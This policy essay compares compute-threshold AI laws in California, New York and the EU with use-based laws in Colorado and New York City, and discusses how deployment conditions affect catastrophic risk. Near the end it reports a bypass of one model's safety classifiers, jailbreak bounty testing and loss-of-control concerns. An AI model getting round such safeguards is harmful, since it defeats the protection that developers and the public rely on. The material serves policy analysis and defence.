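Outside mathematics, choosing the right answer from many attempts is often the hard part. Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that an open-weight DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 per cent of a set of real software faults in one attempt, but 56 per cent when it had 250 attempts and only one had to succeed. The extra attempts are useful to someone who can tell which one succeeded. An attacker can often test hacking code by running it, whereas checking a biological design takes a laboratory and a lot of time. Extra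 inference compute therefore probably increases the risk of cyberattack more than the risk of biological attack.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can usually replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and coding, they think far larger increases in inference compute can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

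This is affordable for a single important task. A model with 60 billion parameters uses about 2.4 × 10^15 operations to write 20,000 tokens, so a thousand attempts of that length take about two hours on one Nvidia A100 at full speed. A determined attacker could easily pay for that, but a company could not spend a thousand times the usual amount on every question from millions of users. The training total is thus a better guide to what a model does in ordinary use than to what a patient attacker can get out of it.

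Toby Ord argued in February 2025 that rapid growth in inference compute would undermine governance based on training thresholds. If a system's ability depends on how much its user spends, a regulator can't infer that ability from the training run. But Ord also pointed out effects that would reduce the danger. The first models to match human experts might be so expensive to run that few copies could work at once. Open or stolen model weights would also be less useful to anyone without a large supply of chips.

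Ord treated computation during training separately. A developer can have a model reason at length, train it to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat the process with the improved model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better than any human at the board game Go in a similar way. The long reasoning takes place during training, so every later user gets the benefit with less computation. The model's training total includes this reasoning only if the law counts the computation that produced the training examples.

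In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) thinks the EU could apply its threshold to reasoning at the time of use only by interpreting computation "used for its training" quite broadly. In a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla (2025) agree that reasoning and synthetic data have weakened the link between pre-training compute and ability. They would keep a compute threshold, but use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability.

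Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggests that a law could count reinforcement learning or even inference compute. Counting reinforcement learning is straightforward, since the developer knows the figure. Inference compute has no final total, because users keep adding to it after release, and a popular chatbot's total mostly reflects how many people use it. It is better to account for inference compute in testing, by giving the model as much computation per task as a well-funded attacker could afford. New York's first frontier AI law moved toward this by requiring developers to describe how they would test whether someone could run a model "with increased computational resources" in a way that made critical harm more likely.

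### How the laws count

*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuned models. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. Below that threshold, many altered copies would have counted as "covered model derivatives", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent them from causing critical harm.

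The definition of a derivative included copies that someone had fine-tuned with less compute than the threshold, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out cheap fine-tuning, even though someone might remove a model's safeguards that way for a few thousand dollars. Pistillo and Villalobos think the definition could have extended to distilled models, but that seems doubtful, because a student has its own parameters and is not a copy of its teacher. An earlier draft of the bill came closer to testing ability. It covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. But that test still depended on training compute, so it is unclear whether it would have covered a distilled student, whose ability comes partly from its teacher.

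The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), better known as SB 53, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, which includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer makes. It has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, and it does not mention distillation or the computation a teacher model uses to generate training examples.

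SB 53 is less clear about a company that makes a small change to someone else's large model. The modified model may count as a frontier model because its total computing power includes the original training run. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and the company that modified the model may have used very little. New York's current law has the same wording, and the law firm Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether it applies to them.

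The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted some distilled models as frontier models. A model qualified if it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, or if it was distilled from such a model using compute that cost more than $5 million. The act defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

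This clause did not cover a student of a student, or a student as large as its teacher. A developer who used a teacher only to score the student's attempts during reinforcement learning could argue that this was not supervised learning. Most importantly, the act's duties applied only to developers who had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The clause would therefore have covered the smaller versions that a leading company makes of its own models, but not copies made by a small company.

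According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026 that removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test for models. The amended act uses almost the same definition of a frontier model as SB 53 and drops the requirement to consider increased computational resources in testing. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

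Under the EU's guidelines (European Commission, 2025), a provider checking whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP should include the compute used to generate any training examples that are not public. This includes examples the provider later discarded, so a provider that generates 100 answers and keeps the best ten should count the compute for all 100. The provider need not count the compute used to train the teacher model or to generate publicly available examples.

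A separate rule determines when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot know or estimate the original's training compute, it should use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. If the original had systemic risk and the modification exceeds the threshold, the law presumes that the new model also has systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers take on these duties only in exceptional circumstances.

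These numbers date from July 2025 and may have changed. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports amendments to the act and new guidance on general-purpose models in the summer of 2026.

### One student under each rule

Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 60 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. It then pays for access to another company's model, which has 400 billion active parameters and took 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train. This teacher model generates 1.2 trillion tokens of answers, using 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The company keeps the better half of the answers and trains its own model, the student, on them, using another 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

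The student's own training takes 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $6.5 million at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024. The distillation stage alone costs about $150,000. At the same price, training the teacher costs about $126 million, and the teacher exceeds the compute and cost thresholds of both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act.

| Rule | What it counts | Result for the student |
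|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Outside the bill, and not a copy of the teacher |
| RAISE Act as passed | The teacher's size and the student's cost | Possibly a frontier model, but its developer has no duties |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Outside both laws, at 9 per cent of the threshold |
| EU threshold of 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, including the teacher's answers | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
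| EU one-third rule, if another company made the base model | 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2.4 per cent of the original | The distilling company is not responsible for the model |

It is unclear whether the student meets the original RAISE Act's $5 million minimum, because the act counted only the cost of a model's "final training run". The student exceeds the minimum if that run includes pre-training, but it cost far less if the run means only the distillation stage. Either way, the company has spent far less than $100 million on frontier models. The act's duties could have applied to the student if the teacher's own developer had made it.

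Of these jurisdictions' thresholds, the student exceeds only the EU's, and only slightly. The total would have been 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, if the company had counted only the answers it kept. It would also have been below the threshold if the company had downloaded the same answers from a public collection. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, which is much larger than either difference. The company may also have to guess how much computation the answers took, because developers of closed models seldom disclose their models' parameter counts.

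More strangely, the one-third rule can impose different duties for identical models, depending on whether the company that modified the base model could estimate its training compute. If the company had started with another developer's base model, it would have needed to use 3 × 10^24 FLOP on the modification to become responsible for the result, and it used less than a tenth of that. But if it had no way to estimate the base model's compute, and that model had no systemic-risk status, the limit would fall to about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The same modification would then exceed the limit and make the company responsible, though only for the ordinary duties of a general-purpose model.

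None of these rules measures what the student can do. Pistillo and Villalobos propose covering every distilled model whose teacher exceeds the compute threshold, regardless of the student's own compute. This would clearly cover the invented student, but also a tiny model that a university trained on a few thousand answers from a leading chatbot. A minimum cost like New York's would exclude most models that are covered unnecessarily in this way. The proposal would also require developers to know how much compute went into their teachers and to track model-written text in data they collect from the web.

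### Regulating the teacher

Defenders of compute thresholds can answer much of this by pointing out that a distilled model needs a strong teacher, which must be trained first. If the teacher exceeds the threshold, its developer must test it for dangerous abilities, and the results give advance warning of what later students may be able to do. In DeepSeek's comparison, the student scored below its teacher on all four tests. A regulator who knows what the best teachers can do therefore has some idea of what to expect from their students.

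The teacher's developer can also make copying harder. It can hide the model's full reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, limit how many questions a customer may ask, and look for accounts that send suspicious numbers of similar requests. A law that requires strong security for the largest models could include these measures, and they would be much easier to enforce than a rule that required a regulator to find every student.

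The reply fails for an open-weight teacher. Once anyone can download the model, its developer cannot see who is using it to write training examples or stop them. A regulator can still require tests before release, but afterwards it can no longer prevent distillation by controlling the teacher. DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model under a licence that expressly allowed distillation.

R1 would also have fallen below both the European and the Californian compute thresholds, since its total training compute was about a third of the European one. It still improved several smaller models when used as their teacher. Teachers below the Californian threshold are probably common, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. A rule on large teachers would not affect the students of those models.

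Jurisdiction is another problem. An American state has little power over a teacher model whose developer does no business there. The EU's rules apply to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the provider is based, but not to a foreign model that its developer offers only outside the EU. Foreign companies can also distill a domestic model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The number of exchanges suggests that a developer's restrictions on access can fail on a large scale, though it does not show how much ability the companies gained.

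A developer might also keep the teacher private and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an "incognito" model. SB 53 covers this case fairly well, because it defines a frontier model by its training, not its release, and requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use. The EU's duties depend on whether a provider places a model on the market. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. It is unclear whether this would cover a teacher that is used only to generate training examples.

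Finally, a student can become more capable than its teacher if the developer follows distillation with reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers, where the teacher's ability no longer sets a limit. Tests of the teacher may then fail to show what the student can do, so the student itself would have to be tested. A law can require those tests only if it has some way to identify the student, and the student's total training compute may be too small to single it out.

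## How rules based on use work and what they measure

A law that covers an AI system because of its use doesn't have to measure compute, so better algorithms and distillation cannot move a system outside its scope. The law does have to define the uses it covers, and someone has to decide whether a particular use fits the definition. In Colorado and New York City, the company using the system usually makes that decision.

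### SB 24-205 as enacted

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it concerned education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, and had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident received the service or opportunity, or on its cost or terms.

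A substantial factor was anything generated by an AI system that assisted in making the decision and was "capable of altering" its outcome. The word "capable" made the test broad. If recruiters consulted an AI system's score for each application, the system met the test even if its scores rarely changed their decisions.

The act excluded systems intended for narrow procedural tasks and some that only detect patterns in past decisions. It also listed 18 excluded technologies, such as calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters and chatbots whose usage policy forbids discriminatory or harmful content. But the act still covered any listed technology that became a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so the list had little effect. Other exemptions applied to systems approved by a federal agency, insurers already subject to Colorado's own rules on algorithms, and banks under equivalent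 supervision.

The act addressed algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent it and tell their customers about the system's training data, limitations and testing. A developer who learned that a system had probably caused discrimination had 90 days to inform the state's Attorney General.

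Deployers, the companies that use the system, had more duties. They had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year and check that it was not discriminating. They also had to tell people about the system before using it to make decisions about them. Anyone who received an unfavourable decision could learn the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the programme and the assessments under certain conditions, but it still owed people reasonable care and these notices.

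### The law that replaced it

No company ever had to comply with these requirements. Colorado moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement less than three weeks later. A pending lawsuit by xAI could delay the new law beyond its start date of 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

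The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops only legal services from the list of areas. The bigger change is that a system's output must now "materially influence" the decision, which means that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. It is no longer enough that a score could have changed the decision.

The new law also imposes fewer duties. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care among the requirements removed. Deployers must still give notice that they use such a system. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, they must explain the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The new law is wider in one respect, because it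 has no exemption for small deployers.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but apply much more narrowly. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover only cases where a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. They don't apply if a reviewer understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. If a recruiter reads every application next to its score and usually follows the score, the system probably falls under both Colorado laws but not California's rules.

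### The EU's list

The EU's AI Act lists its high-risk uses in Annex III. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, the courts, and elections. It includes several government uses that Colorado's laws do not single out, such as assessing the reliability of evidence in a criminal case. The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks, check the training data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it.

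A system in one of these areas is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, such as when it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their work performance or reliability. A tool that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter carefully reviews its rankings.

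These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU amendments that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. As of December 2026, neither Colorado nor the EU is enforcing its rules on high-risk uses, so evidence on how such rules work in practice has to come from elsewhere.

### One model, three uses

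Suppose a company uses one language model to rank job applicants, draft marketing copy and answer its chemists' questions.

| Use | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 | EU Annex III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Covered if the ranking could alter who gets the job | Covered if the ranking affects who gets the job | Covered |
| Drafting marketing copy | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
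| Answering chemistry questions | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Only the ranking contributes to a decision about a particular person's access to something on the lists. SB 26-189 also explicitly excludes advertising and marketing, even for a job or a flat. The EU's list includes software that targets job advertisements at particular people, but not software that only writes the advertisements. Answering a chemistry question involves no decision about a consumer, even if the answer helps someone make a weapon.

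None of these results depends on the model's size or cost. If the company replaced the language model with a simple statistical formula that weighs 50 facts about each applicant, the ranking would still be covered. Fitting the formula to 100,000 past applications, with 100 passes through the data, would take about 3 × 10^9 FLOP, which a phone can do in seconds. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about 30 million billion times higher.

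Small models can do this kind of harm. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan at the University of Washington tested three language models with about 7 billion parameters each, giving them more than 500 real résumés under names that Americans associate with white or Black men or women. The models favoured the white-associated names in 85 per cent of the tests. A developer would have to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 240 trillion tokens, about 15 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, to reach even the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

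In this example the employer is the deployer and has most of the duties. Under SB 26-189, the model's developer owes the employer documentation only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the model for such decisions. Many hiring products involve another company between the developer and the employer. Under the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026), a business that builds an application on other companies' language models, for example, would have to collect whatever documentation those companies owe and pass it on to its customers.

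An employer might also paste job applications into an ordinary chatbot. SB 26-189 excludes chatbots that give consumers information or recommendations if the usage policy forbids using them for consequential decisions and no person intends them for that use. This employer does intend that use, so on a literal reading the exclusion fails and the law covers the employer but not the chatbot's developer.

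### Why the setting suits this kind of harm

When an employer uses software to choose between applicants, a regulator knows in advance who could suffer and how. The applicants are on file, the possible error is rejecting someone unfairly, and the employer makes the same kind of decision often enough for patterns to show. A common measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

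If a tool passes 150 of 500 men and 105 of 500 women, the selection rates are 30 and 21 per cent, and the impact ratio for women, which is their rate divided by the men's, is 0.70. American federal guidelines have treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination since 1978. The ratio cannot show whether the rejected women were equally qualified, and it means little in small samples. If six of 20 men and four of 20 women pass, the difference could easily be chance.

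Better data on outcomes can identify the error itself. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan did this in a 2019 study in *Science*, using records from a large American hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital used commercial software that gave each patient a risk score and automatically selected those in the top 3 per cent for a programme of extra care. The researchers compared the scores with how ill the patients were.

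At the cutoff for selection, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score (4.8 against 3.8 on average), so they had to be sicker to get the same help. The software didn't use race as an input. Its developer designed it to predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The developer found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers to reduce it by 84 per cent by predicting health as well as cost.

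The researchers could find this problem because the setting determined which patients to compare and what a mistake would look like, and because they had the scores, the software's inputs and the later health records, a combination outsiders rarely get. The software's size would not have revealed the problem.

Colorado's new law would still do little about this software, although health care is on its list. It exempts most hospitals, health insurers and their contractors from nearly all its duties except in employment decisions, because a federal health privacy law already covers them. A hospital would mainly have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. The legislature could close this gap by removing the exemption, without changing how the law defines a consequential decision.

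SB 24-205 required deployers to check every year whether their systems discriminated, which would have produced some of the evidence that makes the setting a useful measure. SB 26-189, which replaced it, requires deployers to keep records that demonstrate compliance and to explain individual decisions, but not to compare results across groups. A rejected applicant cannot tell from an accurate explanation of one decision that the tool passes 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women.

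### Classifying real systems

appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, tried in 2023 to classify 106 systems that companies used or planned to use, applying the draft of the EU's act. It judged 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent not, and could not settle the remaining 40 per cent. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anything from 18 to 58 per cent, whereas the European Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent across the market. Many of the unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

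The sample was not representative, and appliedAI's business members have an interest in clearer and lighter rules. The final act also differs from the draft in adding exceptions for minor tasks. These probably settle some of the unclear cases and create others, since a company now has to judge whether a task is merely preparatory. The Commission missed the act's February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with practical examples. Even so, 40 per cent is a large share of cases in which to be unsure which rules apply, whereas disputes over how to count training compute affect only the few models close to the threshold.

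Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary with impact ratios by sex and race, and notify applicants. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's rules narrowed this to tools whose output an employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule other conclusions.

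For a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, each fewer than 5 per cent of the total. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some probably used no such tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers call the result "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. They also point out that an employer with a bad audit result might prefer to publish nothing, since the figures could support a discrimination lawsuit.

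In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the responsible city agency had enforced the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these may not be actual violations, but the difference suggests that a regulator who looks only at what companies publish will miss most violations.

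### How a deployer's own judgment produces misses

Whether each of these laws applies depends on how much a tool contributed to a decision, which the deployer judges first and often alone. SB 24-205 covered a tool if its output could alter the outcome. A deployer could have argued that its staff treated a score as background information, but it would have been hard to argue that the score could never have made a difference. SB 26-189 covers a tool if its output did affect the outcome, which depends on what a recruiter, for example, was thinking.

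The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two ways to interpret the new test. Both presume that a score influenced a decision if the score concerned the person, the decision-maker saw it or used it to screen information before deciding, and the decision agreed with it. They differ mainly in how a deployer can rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, the deployer might show that the decision-maker recorded a judgment before seeing the score, never saw it, or decided against it. Under Standard 2, the deployer might show that a knowledgeable person with authority to decide reviewed substantial other information, and that this information supported the decision.

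Byte Back (2026) observes that Standard 2 makes it easier to claim that a tool is not covered by the law. The department adopted this standard in its revised draft of 6 October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce.

Suppose 400 people apply for a job, a tool ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 40 applications and interviews ten people. The recruiter can show an independent review of those 40, but nobody reviewed the other 360, so the presumption should stand for them under either standard. An employer who thinks "our recruiter chose the ten" may still sincerely conclude that the tool only sorted the applications. The 360 applicants then receive no notice or explanation, so nothing prompts them to complain.

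Crenshaw objects to even the weaker form of the presumption. A trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the tool, so treating agreement as a sign of influence "conflates correlation with causation". Crenshaw is right that agreement alone does not prove influence, because a tool and a recruiter will often agree if both are good at spotting strong candidates.

However, a reviewer who defers to the tool produces the same agreement, possibly without noticing. Wilson and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 528 people who chose between job candidates. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI system strongly favoured one group, they followed its preference up to about 90 per cent of the time. Professional recruiters might be influenced less than these participants were. But the participants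 saw information about each candidate and were free to disagree, which is much of what counts as evidence of independence under Standard 2.

Reviewers' agreement with the tool is much easier to distinguish from deference if they record their own judgment before seeing the score. This takes them a little more time, and Standard 1 lists it as evidence, though neither standard requires it. An employer could also measure the tool's influence directly by comparing decisions made with and without it on a random sample of applications.

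When companies misclassify their own tools, the Attorney General is unlikely to correct many of the mistakes. Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 26-189's disclosure duties and consumer rights, and the legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the Attorney General can sue, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. Crenshaw reports that, while companies adjust, the office plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which would not include a company misjudging its own tool in good faith. Consumer groups including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) have asked the Attorney General's department for stronger rules.

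The EU's approach to profiling avoids much of this problem because a developer can tell whether its product scores or ranks people without knowing how much weight users give the scores. A developer that claims the exception for minor tasks must also document its reasoning and register the system, so the authorities at least have a list of claims to check. Colorado could similarly cover every tool that scores or ranks people in the listed areas. This would include some tools that recruiters ignore, but under SB 26-189 their employers would have to do little more than give notice, keep some records and occasionally take a second look at a rejected application.

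## What deployment adds to catastrophic risk

A system's deployment context includes both the sector or decision it is used for, such as hiring or the control of a power grid, and its operating conditions, which include who has access to it, what tools and permissions it has, and what safeguards and monitoring surround it. The debate over SB 1047 often conflated the two. Colorado's laws identify a system only by the kind of decision it contributes to. Operating conditions strongly affect catastrophic risk, while the sector matters much less unless a malfunction could itself do great damage.

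A model's access rules and safeguards vary separately from where and how it is used. A bank and a hospital might run the same chatbot with the same access rules and safeguards. Within the hospital, one employee might only type questions into it, while another might connect it to the internet and let it place orders with suppliers.

Safety engineers usually define in advance where and how a system will be used. They assess a self-driving car, for example, for a set range of road layouts, speed limits and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety and contrast it with "upstream" safety, which concerns a general model's properties in any application, such as whether it can evade human control. A carmaker can restrict a car to motorways in dry weather, whereas the developer of a general model cannot list the tasks that millions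 of customers will give it. The developer still decides who gets an account, what the model can connect to and which requests to block.

### A harmless request with a harmful purpose

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at a model alone. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or file. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as many ordinary work emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the criminal has no reason to show the model. The model would have to refuse to write any emails to guarantee that it never wrote a phishing email.

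In this case the model helps the criminal while following all its rules, whereas a jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to break them. Better training cannot solve the problem, because the criminal chooses which facts to give the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to biological weapons. Most questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary laboratory work, so a developer could rule out helping an attacker only by making the model refuse all bioengineering requests. They conclude that the main defences belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses already work against phishing, whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's whole history, perhaps after an attack has revealed the user's purpose. This gives the company far more information than the model has from one request.

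Narayanan and Kapoor's argument shows that a model often cannot tell what a user intends, but not that the model's ability is unimportant. Ability matters little for phishing, because even a weak model can write a convincing email, but a weak model cannot find an unknown flaw in a bank's software, however favourable the context. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that some precautions work best at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, so a blanket rule for either is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse and consider it weaker for accidents, whereas SB 1047 also covered harm by autonomous models.

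When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. This came close to the blanket refusal that the paper had used two years earlier to illustrate the limits of safeguards. It supports the paper's claim that harmful and harmless requests are hard to separate, and it shows that a developer may accept blocking harmless requests in order to block harmful ones.

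### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what people could already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring marginal risk rather than asking whether someone could misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. With many other researchers, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated detection of software flaws and substantial for sexual images made without the subject's consent. The judgement about software flaws predates the rapid progress AISI has measured, so it is poor evidence about 2026 models.

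Both of California's bills included a version of this test. *My takes on SB 1047*, a LessWrong post, points out that SB 1047's exclusion for information available elsewhere was narrower than many people believed. A developer could still have been responsible for public information that only a specialist would know how to find. That limit seems sensible if the main worry is that AI gives novices the knowledge of experts.

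The bills also differed on which other sources of the same information count. Under SB 1047, the other source could be any model too small for the bill to cover. SB 53, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), excludes information only if it is publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a large general model that people can adapt to many tasks, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

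This choice of baseline matters because small increases in risk add up. Suppose a novice has a 1 per cent chance of completing an attack without AI, and ten successive models each raise it by 0.2 percentage points. The chance has tripled to 3 per cent, though every developer can truthfully claim to have added almost nothing to the previous model. A regulator should compare a new model with existing ones when deciding whether its release makes things worse, and with a world without AI when deciding whether AI as a whole needs safeguards.

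Anthropic used existing models as the baseline in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The company concluded that the bypass had exposed none of Fable's unusual abilities. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but others can check it by running the same tests.

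### From ability to harm

A model adds to catastrophic risk through deliberate misuse only if it has a relevant ability, someone who intends harm gets access to it, and the defences around the target are too weak. In a malfunction, the system itself takes a harmful action that nobody intended. In its summary of expert views, CFG's *We have no Science of safe AI* also separates malicious use from malfunction, which ranges from a product put in the wrong environment to loss of control over an autonomous system.

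A simple formula shows how the links combine for misuse:

extra attacks per year = N × q × (s1 − s0) × (1 − d)

N is the number of people who can use the model's dangerous abilities, and q is the share of them who attempt an attack in a given year. Without defences, an attempt would succeed with probability s1 using the model and s0 using other tools, so s1 − s0 is the model's marginal contribution. Defences stop a share d of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

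The quality of vetting can matter more than the number of users, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 million people have access to a model, one in ten million attempts an attack each year, the model raises the chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent, and defences stop half of the attacks. The model then adds 0.1 attacks a year, or one every ten years. If the developer restricts access to 10,000 vetted people who are no more dangerous than anyone else, the figure falls ten-thousandfold. But attackers look for access. If vetting lets through one person who attempts an attack every year, the figure is 0.01, only a tenfold reduction from open access.

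The table sets out what a regulator could learn about each link.

| Link | From the sector or decision | From the operating conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Nothing about what the model can do | What tools and memory add, but not the model's underlying skill |
| Access | Which organisation uses the system | Who has an account and what it allows, while the developer controls the model |
| Intent | Nothing about a user who hides it | Some signs, from identity checks and patterns of requests |
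| Malfunction | Where an error would do the most damage | Which actions a faulty system could take, and whether anyone would notice |
| Weak defences | Which targets need protection | The developer's own safeguards, but not the target's |

Neither column replaces tests of the model's ability, and neither gives much information about defences such as hospital capacity or the security of a water company's computers. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) treats technical safeguards on AI and wider societal measures as separate kinds of protection against biological misuse.

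Even a measure of operating conditions can misrepresent risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentions the number of users as a possible threshold. This is a reasonable measure of how many people a fault could affect, but it can understate the risk of misuse, because a developer may give the most dangerous version of a model to the fewest people, as Anthropic did in 2026.

### One model under different conditions

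In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products, as *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. It released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects one, Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers instead of Fable.

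Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model at the time. Fable 5 comes from the same training, but in Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, classifiers kept it from making any progress. Training compute therefore cannot explain the difference, and neither can the sector, since an infrastructure company could use both products.

The protection is strong but incomplete. More than 1,000 hours of testing in a public bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that would let a user work as if the safeguards were absent. AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. These results come mostly from the developer, Anthropic, which thinks that nobody can completely prevent such jailbreaks.

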